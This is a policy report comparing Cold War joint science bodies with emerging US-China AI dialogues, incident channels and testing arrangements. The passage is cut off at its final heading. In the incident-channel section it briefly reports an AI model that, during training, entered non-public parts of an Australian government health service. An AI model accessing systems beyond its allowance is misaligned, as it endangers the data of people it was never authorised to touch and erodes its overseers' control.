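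CERN's council treated Dubna separately from Russia and kept its agreement with the institute. Dubna is formally an international organisation, although Russia hosts it and pays most of its budget. Some physicists in Russia could therefore keep working with CERN because Dubna employed them. This distinction preserved a connection that CERN would otherwise have had to rebuild, though it may look artificial. The case also shows how much a host's neutrality depends on its members. CERN had kept working with Soviet scientists after the invasion of Afghanistan, but Ukraine was a European country and an associate member of CERN.

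### What a neutral host gave and what it cost

For smallpox, the WHO was most useful in proving that the disease was gone. Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed this, and some governments had hidden cases in the past. A certificate from Washington or Moscow alone would have convinced far fewer people than one from the WHO. From 1973 the WHO sent 22 international commissions to 63 countries, each visit at least two years after the last known case. The commissions included scientists who doubted that eradication had succeeded. In 1974 Indonesia told the visiting commission it could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example.

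Manela points out that the WHO could also take credit that neither superpower would have given the other. Its neutrality let Henderson use the contacts of both. American and Soviet diplomats each pressed uncooperative health officials in countries where they had influence. When Somalia was hiding cases, Henderson got reports of them from the Russian embassy (VOA, 2009).

WHO itself supplied few people. Henderson had a headquarters staff of nine and never more than 150 international staff in the field, most of them on loan from governments or hired specially for the programme. This gave him a team that stayed committed to one task for years. Many permanent WHO officials were sceptical throughout, because they thought the money should go to basic health services.

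The WHO's procedures were slow. Vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the organisation turned down a proposal to keep some in reserve. Before 1967, it could take just as long to accept and ship donated vaccine. Henderson's unit cut the processing time to between six and eight weeks, then built up a stock in Geneva that it could send out within three days.

Money was hard to move between regions because the WHO divided its budget among regional offices, which rarely gave up their shares. By the end of 1970 the Americas had almost eliminated smallpox and could use at most $300,000 of the $569,000 set aside for the coming year. Henderson wanted to move some of the money to Asia and Africa, where the need was greater, but the director-general left the allocations unchanged.

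Wider politics within the WHO sometimes helped the smallpox programme. In 1966 the United States and France tried to limit the WHO budget that included the first substantial funding for smallpox. Developing countries outvoted them, but the budget won the required two-thirds majority by only a few votes. A programme run by the superpowers alone might have started with less money.

The failure of the malaria campaign hurt the smallpox programme more. UNICEF was so disappointed that it decided not to support another eradication effort, and it gave nothing after 1972. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox in the world was in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. More money did arrive, but his staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for each contribution.

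## What made these arrangements last, and what left them empty?

The smallpox programme nearly ran out of money while succeeding, whereas several US-Soviet exchange agreements stayed in force for years after most of the work under them had stopped. The features that helped a joint body survive a crisis seem to have been mostly different from those that helped it produce something governments wanted.

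### Thirteen cases compared

The table scores thirteen joint bodies and projects. The scores are rough, and a historian could reasonably change some of them. Three columns measure success. "Durable" means the body or project survived a crisis, "joint result" means it produced something neither side could have produced alone, and "used" means it produced something governments used. The other columns are possible causes of success. "Non-governmental" means the members were academies or individuals, even if a state controlled them. "Several funders" means the work could have continued if one of the rival governments had stopped paying. "Waiting user" means somebody already wanted the result.

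| Body | Durable | Joint result | Used | Narrow task | Non-governmental | Several funders | Equal contributions | Unclassified | Waiting user | Neutral site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Pugwash | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| CISAC talks | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No |
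| Academy exchange visits | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Science and technology agreement | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Health agreements | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Apollo-Soyuz | Untested | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
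| Joint Verification Experiment | Untested | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smallpox eradication | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| US-China weapons laboratories | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| ISTC, Moscow | Untested | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |

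Smallpox eradication gets only "partly" for durability because most of the work took place during détente.

### What helped bodies survive

Having several funders is the feature most closely associated with durability. Of the four bodies that clearly kept working through a crisis, IIASA, the Group of Scientific Experts and the IAEA had several funders, while Pugwash's finances are unclear. No body known to lack several funders clearly kept working through a crisis. Even with several foreign funders, though, the ISTC had to leave Moscow once Russia no longer wanted it.

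Non-governmental membership kept the Americans in IIASA but not the British, so it seems to have helped only where private money was available. It also wasn't essential for an arrangement to last, since the Group of Scientific Experts reported to an official disarmament conference and still met throughout the 1980s.

CISAC's talks survived the crisis over the Cox report, while the US-China laboratory programme did not. The comparison is fairly close because both dealt with some of the same Chinese institutions. But CISAC's members mostly talked, so accusations about stolen laboratory secrets probably did them less harm, whatever CISAC's legal status.

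Equal contributions probably matter less than whether each side gets something it wants. They made IIASA easier to set up, but the institute survived for years after the American side had stopped paying its full share. The smallpox programme did well with very unequal contributions, while the US-China laboratory programme, in which each laboratory paid its own way, lasted only about five years.

A neutral site also helped mainly at the start. Austria's neutrality and tax privileges made it easier for IIASA's founders to agree on a location. But the Joint Verification Experiment had to take place at the two rivals' own test sites, where the explosions were. CERN's location near Geneva also didn't stop its member governments from ending cooperation with Russia.

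Avoiding classified work did not reliably protect joint programmes. Fears of espionage damaged both IIASA and the US-China laboratory programme, although neither involved secret work. The Joint Verification Experiment succeeded at two highly secret sites, but only briefly and at a time when both governments badly needed it to work.

### What made the results useful

Governments clearly used the results of four bodies, all of which had a narrow technical task. None of the seven bodies with broader tasks produced results that governments clearly used.

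IIASA offers the best test of this because it produced both an acid rain model and a world energy study, with the same kind of staff and funding. Only the acid rain model, which had the narrower task, clearly helped negotiators.

A narrow task did not make a body durable, however. The US-China laboratories had one, yet their cooperation ended, while IIASA survived with a broad remit. A broad remit may even help a body survive, because the body can change subjects when one becomes awkward or unproductive. The Economic Community of West African States, which governments founded in 1975 to integrate their economies, is an example from outside the Cold War rivalry. According to Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, it achieved little on trade but became much more effective in security, which it took up in 1990.

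It is partly circular to say that results get used when a user is waiting for them, since governments will not use something that none of them wants. The cases where the user came later are more informative. The Group of Scientific Experts spent most of its 20 years designing a network for a treaty that did not yet exist. The Apollo-Soyuz docking design had no second joint mission to be used on, but it influenced the Shuttle's visits to Mir two decades later. So work can be worth doing before anyone needs it, if someone keeps funding it or at least keeps the designs.

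### How common are hollow organisations?

Hollow institutions are also common outside US-Soviet science. Gray examined international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52 percent as alive, 10 percent as essentially dead and nearly 38 percent as "zombies". Living organisations held at least one internal meeting a year and made some progress towards their goals. Zombies kept their offices open and met fairly regularly but achieved little.

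In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. By this measure, the US-Soviet academy exchange had fallen to about 30 percent of its mid-1970s volume by the early 1980s. This comparison reveals a decline while the organisation still exists, but it does not measure the quality of the remaining visits.

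Gray attributes the difference between living organisations and zombies to staff. An organisation does better if it can attract talented people and let them make policy, and an attractive location helps it recruit them. IIASA fits this explanation only in part. Its director won the freedom to choose research leaders, but American academics had ranked Vienna very low as a place to work.

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) also links staff numbers to survival. Debre and Dijkstra studied 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant factor explaining which ones died. Treaty clauses that let members adapt an organisation to new circumstances made no measurable difference, which surprised them because governments negotiate these clauses carefully. They accept that powerful states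 may put more money into organisations they want to keep, in which case a large staff would be a sign of support and not the reason for survival.

The Cold War cases offer little evidence that a joint body needs a large staff. The Group of Scientific Experts was a committee, and Henderson ran the smallpox programme with nine people at headquarters. Most of the organisations in these statistical studies did not have two hostile nuclear powers as their leading members, so the studies may not apply well to bodies that did.

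### Why these comparisons could mislead

Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven causes, which could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent. Several of the causes also occur together. The Group of Scientific Experts, the smallpox programme and IAEA safeguards have the same scores on five of the seven. All three had narrow tasks, several funders and neutral sites, and none had non-governmental membership or equal contributions. Their success could come from any of these features or from something the table leaves out, such as the many other countries that wanted the work to continue.

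Institutions that lasted are also easier to study. Long histories have been written about IIASA, while most of the working groups of the 1970s left little more than a line in an audit. Participants often wrote the histories themselves. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian Lodovica Clavarino notes that Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it. Siddiqui and colleagues cite US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety. This one success shows that rivals can cooperate on a sensitive subject, but not how often such attempts work.

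Survival is fairly common among intergovernmental organisations. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that more than a third of those created since 1815 have died. Debre and Dijkstra give the count as 218 out of 561, so about 61 percent still exist. This death rate is much higher than Gray's, probably because it covers two centuries and every kind of intergovernmental organisation. At either rate, survival is weak evidence that a body's founders designed it well.

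Governments also choose what to cooperate on. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states usually comply with the treaties they sign, but that this may be because those treaties require little they would not have done anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* adds that compliance figures alone cannot show whether a treaty changed behaviour. Researchers first have to account for why states signed.

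Joint science has the same problem, since a successful record may show mainly that governments picked something easy to accept. The Soviet Union came to support nuclear safeguards that would mostly apply to other countries, and the Reagan administration renewed the health agreements while letting others lapse.

### Did cooperation cause the thaws?

Cooperation in space closely followed the political relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Soviet Space Cooperation* argues that détente made Apollo-Soyuz possible and that the mission's success in turn "gave detente another push forward". Any such push did not last. *Soviet/Russian-American space cooperation*, a 1997 thesis, says that the end of détente and political leaders' lack of interest ruled out similar projects until at least 1985.

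Cooperation did not depend only on politics. Cross (2022) argues in *International Cooperation during the Space Race* that there was much more cooperation before the Moon landing than people usually recognise, despite crises such as the one over Cuba. Planetary research was also an exception when other US-Soviet space cooperation declined. Whelan explains in *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space* that the scientists could build on earlier contacts, including a June 1974 conference where nearly 40 Americans and 75 Soviets exchanged ideas about the Moon and planets.

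Comparing bodies that faced the same crisis can reduce the problem. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting while the American academy suspended its workshops, and participation fell far more under the science and technology agreement than under the atomic energy one. The shared political climate cannot explain these differences. But the comparison does not show that design was responsible, because officials may have spared the projects they already valued.

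### Can experts change what governments want?

In political science, the main theory of how scientists influence cooperation is about "epistemic communities". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
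- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy goal

In Haas's theory, leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, especially after a shock. They ask experts, who explain how the problem works and what different policies would probably do. Some experts then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become part of routine policy. If experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, their governments may move towards the same policy. Haas thinks cooperation that starts this way can continue after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

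*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applies the theory to nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models of what one would be like. Adler argues that the American experts who supplied these played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control. The debate over missile defence fits this account fairly well, because Soviet officials came to give the same reasons for limits that American scientists had.

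The 1959 dispute fits Haas's account badly, because American and Soviet seismologists split along national lines over the same data. In his terms, they lacked shared standards for judging evidence. Haas acknowledges that politics tends to decide the outcome when the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided. Joint calibration was probably valuable because it gave both sides a shared standard.

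Haas also accepts that power limits what experts can do. Studies of earlier technical cooperation found that governments guarded their independence on technical questions as closely as on security, and became less willing to coordinate once they understood the political drawbacks. G. John Ikenberry, a contributor to Haas's collection, found that economists after the Second World War could agree only on subjects removed from everyday politics.

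Another objection is that the experts were not independent. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that leading American arms control scientists represented weapons contractors and other powerful military institutions. American strategists were discussing how to protect their retaliatory weapons before they developed the theory of "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should ever be tempted to strike first. Wilson says they often used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons, and always argued for more weapons research.

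According to one reviewer in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, American and Soviet delegates to Pugwash in the 1960s took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while Japanese members wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Both groups had similar expertise, so expertise cannot explain why the superpowers' delegates preferred arms control to abolition. The American and Soviet delegates may have prevailed partly because their proposals left both arsenals in place.

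### The realist reply

Realists argue that states use international bodies to pursue interests they already have. If this is right, scientists seem influential mainly when governments want what the scientists recommend. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes mixed motives behind the ABM treaty, which is consistent with this view. The Soviet change of position on nuclear safeguards is also consistent with it, since the change probably had more to do with West Germany and China than with persuasion by experts.

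The end of the Cold War is the hardest case for anyone who argues that ideas shaped Soviet policy. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic pressure influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s much more than scholars had thought. Robert English replied that Gorbachev and his advisers acted out of conviction and that economic decline alone could not explain their choices.

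In their answer, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) accept that the advisers were sincere but ask why sceptical officials went along. In their account, Gorbachev's best argument with these officials was economic necessity, and even hardliners had no coherent alternative to cutting military commitments. English's main evidence of such an alternative was a plan that two senior Soviet officers had favoured under Brezhnev. But the plan included leaving costly commitments in poor countries, staying out of Afghanistan and reducing the army, so it was itself a form of retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that decline made retreat the most likely outcome, though not inevitable.

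Their argument also applies to the Joint Verification Experiment and the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Both followed Gorbachev's rise, and a Soviet leadership under economic pressure had reasons to want arms control whatever seismologists told it. But economic pressure cannot explain why the agreements took the form they did. Soviet leaders still needed technical knowledge to decide where to put a seismometer or to estimate how many kilotons an explosion released. Risse-Kappen makes a similar point about Soviet foreign policy in general in *Ideas do not float freely*, arguing that realist explanations cannot account for the specific content of the change.

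The realist view is weak without evidence that the shared interests existed before the cooperation began, because almost any cooperation can look like a result of shared interests afterwards. Debre and Dijkstra also found that wars between members and shifts in power did not significantly explain which organisations died.

There is also little systematic evidence for the expert theory. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, finds that the concept has developed little since 1992 and that most research looks narrowly at groups of scientists, often one case at a time. A committed network did not always keep programmes going, either. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the scientists and strategists who supported US-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, reports that many joint initiatives eventually faltered.

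### How confident can we be?

The best-supported conclusion is that a narrow task with a clear user makes a useful result more likely. The two projects at IIASA, the contrast between Apollo-Soyuz and the slower exchanges of the same years, and the American evaluations of the détente programmes all support this. We can be fairly confident in it, though governments may be more willing to set a narrow task when they already agree, and that agreement may explain some of the success.

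There is moderate evidence that money from outside the rival governments helps a body outlast a crisis, and IIASA is the clearest example. Non-governmental membership seems to help mainly by making such money possible. There is weak evidence that equal contributions or a neutral site help a body last, although both can make one easier to found.

It is harder to say whether rivals could share secret work for years. None of the thirteen cases shows them doing so, but few governments seem to have tried.

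Political relations almost certainly influenced scientific cooperation more than the reverse. Governments' interests usually determined whether joint work could begin, while experts had more influence over its content. No one has proven that working together made the rivals less hostile.

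## What do the United States and China have to build on in AI?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had an official dialogue on AI and had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Some American and Chinese experts had been meeting since 2019. But neither government had announced a joint test of any AI model, so the two countries had mostly discussions to build on.

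### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers this an important point of agreement, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). She also sees signs that both countries are putting more AI into nuclear and related systems. The agreement does not rule this out, since a leader could order a launch on an AI system's advice and still comply.

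The subject returned to the leaders' agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Shortly before, the American company Anthropic had given a limited group access to Mythos, a model that raised fears of AI-assisted hacking. Chinese officials at first saw the claims about Mythos as hype or as a pretext for denying China access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics systems exposed. China therefore had its own reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

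The summit settled little. Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the visit had given official talks on AI a more practical framework. By July the governments were planning AI talks for September, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

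### What the two sides agreed in September

That session was part of trade negotiations. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

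Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. Afterwards, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel in nearly identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprints the two announcements side by side. The governments' statements from September to November differ in several ways.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
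|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next session | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Content of the dialogue | Risks and benefits, and later also methods of testing models | Risks and benefits |
| Global governance | The dialogue must not lead to it | The UN should be its main channel |
| Military use | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

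The difference over the name is minor but odd. According to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

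The disagreement over global governance is more serious. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments could still compare technical methods, but they might well quarrel if China took the results to the UN.

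### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the most specific account so far of what the dialogue might do. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary of the September agreement, however, does not mention testing. The goal is also modest, because explaining methods to each other falls well short of joint calibration.

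On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting again three days later.

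Trump told NBC after the meeting in Shenzhen that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he opposed strong rules to control AI.

The next day Bessent also reported an understanding about military AI, but he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later in the interview he said only that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The narrower version would let an AI system choose targets during a small operation, or respond to a cyberattack, without a human. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

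The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm that Xi made a specific promise about military operations.

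It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as that session. Neither his account of the summit nor Xinhua's mentions a meeting of technical experts.

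### Who would send an alert, and when?

The incident channel is also undefined. Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the other side should do after a warning. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) raised much the same questions in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

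A case from June 2026 shows why the reporting threshold matters. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether an accident without obvious damage was serious enough to report. Reporting it would embarrass an American company, but if they stayed silent, Chinese investigators might find the intrusion and mistake it for an American attack.

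China's record with existing hotlines is discouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. This delay may matter less for warnings than for negotiations, because the receiving side does not have to answer a warning at once. But the sender still needs permission to report its own accident. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

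So far the senior people on both sides have been economic officials. They have good access to their leaders, but testing a model or judging an incident requires other skills. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department also has formal responsibility for AI, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for the national security aspects of AI.

The arrangement also ties AI to trade. A tariff truce expires in January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to discuss it in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too, much as several US-Soviet science agreements lapsed during disputes over Afghanistan and Poland.

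### The experts who already meet

The longest-running AI dialogue between the two countries is an unofficial one between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They have held 12 rounds since October 2019, with nearly 40 experts taking part, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Two private foundations pay for the meetings. The dialogue continued through the pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president.

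Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with parallel American and Chinese definitions. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary took five years, which is fairly quick compared with the 20 years of meetings American and Chinese scientists took to produce their nuclear glossary. However, the United States has no procedure for passing the new definitions to the government agency that writes technical standards.

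In September 2026 two participants in the dialogue published proposals modelled partly on nuclear arms control. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only a human should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. Jiang worries in particular that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, the other's might treat the response as an attack, and both could escalate before anyone understood what had happened.

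Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding suggest this is a real danger. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. American, Chinese and other researchers have met five times since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines", including AI systems that copy themselves without human approval and AI that helps develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025 they discussed how AI systems deceive people. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

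China Focus argues that this kind of cooperation grew while official relations froze because it depended on private money rather than political sponsorship. That fits the Cold War cases, in which bodies with several funders generally lasted longer. But the essay describes the work as "joint production of technical knowledge", which seems to overstate it. Its main examples are a glossary, statements of principle and lists of research priorities, none of which required American and Chinese scientists to run an experiment together. Conversation is easier to sustain than laboratory work. The scientists' arms control talks with China, for example, outlasted the weapons laboratories' programme of the 1990s.

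American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more generally. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the two countries published more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries, and about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010. The number grew only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021. These figures are old and cover all AI research, so they indicate how much researchers from the two countries have worked together, but not how much of that work was on safety.

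### The bodies that test models

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposes the chip restrictions. After testing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI reported in September 2025 that they were less capable and less secure than leading American models.

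CAISI could do this without Chinese help because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Chinese testers cannot examine the leading American models in the same way because their developers keep the weights secret. American testers can already run many Chinese models on their own computers, so they need cooperation less than Chinese testers do.

China has no close equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network dates from February 2025, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions launched it. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe it as a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute. Two of its members are research agencies with direct ties to the government. Those ties may help the network influence Chinese policy, but they make it harder for Western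 researchers to tell whether a Chinese colleague's views are independent.

A network can share work between good laboratories, but the United States would have to find out which member could make commitments on China's behalf. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, suggests that the governments could begin by exchanging limited, nonsensitive technical information, though even then each side would have to name someone to receive it.

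### The science agreement and the energy centre

The two countries also have a general agreement on science and technology, which Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed in January 1979. Like most of the US-Soviet agreements of the 1970s, it has no budget of its own. It survived the Tiananmen crackdown and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Some of the joint research was valuable. In the 1990s American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 Chinese women and found that folic acid pills, taken before and early in pregnancy, prevented serious birth defects. China later gave the pills free to rural women. The Americans could not have done the study at home, because it needed a very large number of pregnancies in a population where these defects were common and few women already took the pills.

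Critics in Congress thought the agreement helped China acquire American technology, and the Biden administration extended it for only six months at a time before letting it lapse in August 2024. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research, with new rules on researcher safety and data sharing. The US government excluded "critical and emerging technologies", which in its view include AI, so the agreement is unlikely to support joint work on frontier models, even for safety.

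The US-China Clean Energy Research Center shows how the two governments once handled commercially valuable research. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in 2009, with a planned budget of $150 million over five years, half from each country. The center was a network of existing laboratories and companies working on coal, vehicles and buildings. Each country funded only its own researchers.

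Participants in the energy centre, which closed after its second five-year phase, signed plans for managing inventions before they started work. They kept the technology they brought with them and owned what they invented alone, and the plans set out how partners would agree on rights to joint inventions. This gave companies a clearer idea of what they risked by taking part. Such plans help less with AI evaluations, where the main worry is often secrecy. An inventor gets a patent by publishing the design, but a government may not want anyone to see its test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

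### Applying the three tests

This table judges the American and Chinese arrangements by the same tests as the Cold War bodies.

| Arrangement | Durable | Joint result | Used by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue | Untested | None announced | No sign yet |
| AI incident channel | Untested | None announced | No sign yet |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Yes | Yes, the glossary | Unclear |
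| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Partly | Partly, joint statements | Unclear |
| Science and technology agreement | Yes, but now narrower | Yes | Yes, in health |
| Clean Energy Research Center | No | Partly | Unclear |

The chip restrictions of 16 November were too small a shock to show whether the official dialogue is durable. Washington imposed them itself, and both leaders wanted the summit to succeed. A better test would be a serious AI incident, or a dispute over Taiwan.

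The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have had some influence on governments. Its members discuss subjects such as AI's role in nuclear weapons, and five years after the dialogue began, Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use them. But officials had their own reasons to want the agreement, which required neither side to give up anything it was known to be planning. This makes the dialogue's influence hard to judge, and historians have the same difficulty with Pugwash's influence on the missile defence treaty.

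## Which lessons carry over to AI safety research?

American and Chinese experts have produced glossaries and joint statements on AI, but testing a model together would be a much bigger step. The Cold War advice to choose a narrow task whose results someone already needs applies to AI about as well as it did to seismology. Cold War rivals also found ways to measure something together without giving it away. This is harder to do with AI, because a tester with a model's weights could copy the whole model.

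### How AI differs from bombs and acid rain

In 1988 the US and Soviet governments could open their nuclear test sites to each other because they controlled the sites and the bombs. Private companies hold most of the leading AI models, and they can refuse to cooperate. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. In July 2026 Chinese AI companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Observers saw this as a sign of Beijing's caution, so the companies may not have decided alone.

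So an agreement between governments, which was enough for the Joint Verification Experiment, would not be enough for a joint test of a company's model. But the lesson of the US-China weapons laboratories still holds, because either government could stop the work. China reportedly requires people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad (Nusca 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

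AI also changes much faster than the things Cold War scientists measured. The rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same, so a formula calibrated there in 1988 would have remained useful for decades. Methods for testing AI can go out of date within months. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A single joint calibration would lose its value quickly, and the Group of Scientific Experts' 20-year schedule would be far too slow. The Group's practice of keeping a team together and repeating its trials matters more for AI, because the calibration would need regular updating.

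Accounting can reveal a theft of nuclear material because some of it goes missing, but copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Even a user who never sees the weights can extract some of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. IIASA could be open to almost everyone because it held few secrets, so a laboratory with a frontier model could not follow its example. The approach used for Apollo-Soyuz carries over better. Its engineers agreed on the parts that had to meet and kept the rest to themselves. Physical inspection also carries over better if it covers the chips that run AI, because inspectors can count them.

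Finally, AI companies compete to sell the models that a joint body would test, whereas nobody was competing to sell acid rain forecasts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete fiercely but share safety information. This works when the information gives neither company much advantage. Commercial value makes broad exchanges riskier than they were at IIASA, but it need not rule out inspection. West Germany and Japan feared for their industrial secrets, but they accepted nuclear safeguards after winning limits on where inspectors could go.

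### Can safety research be separated from capability?

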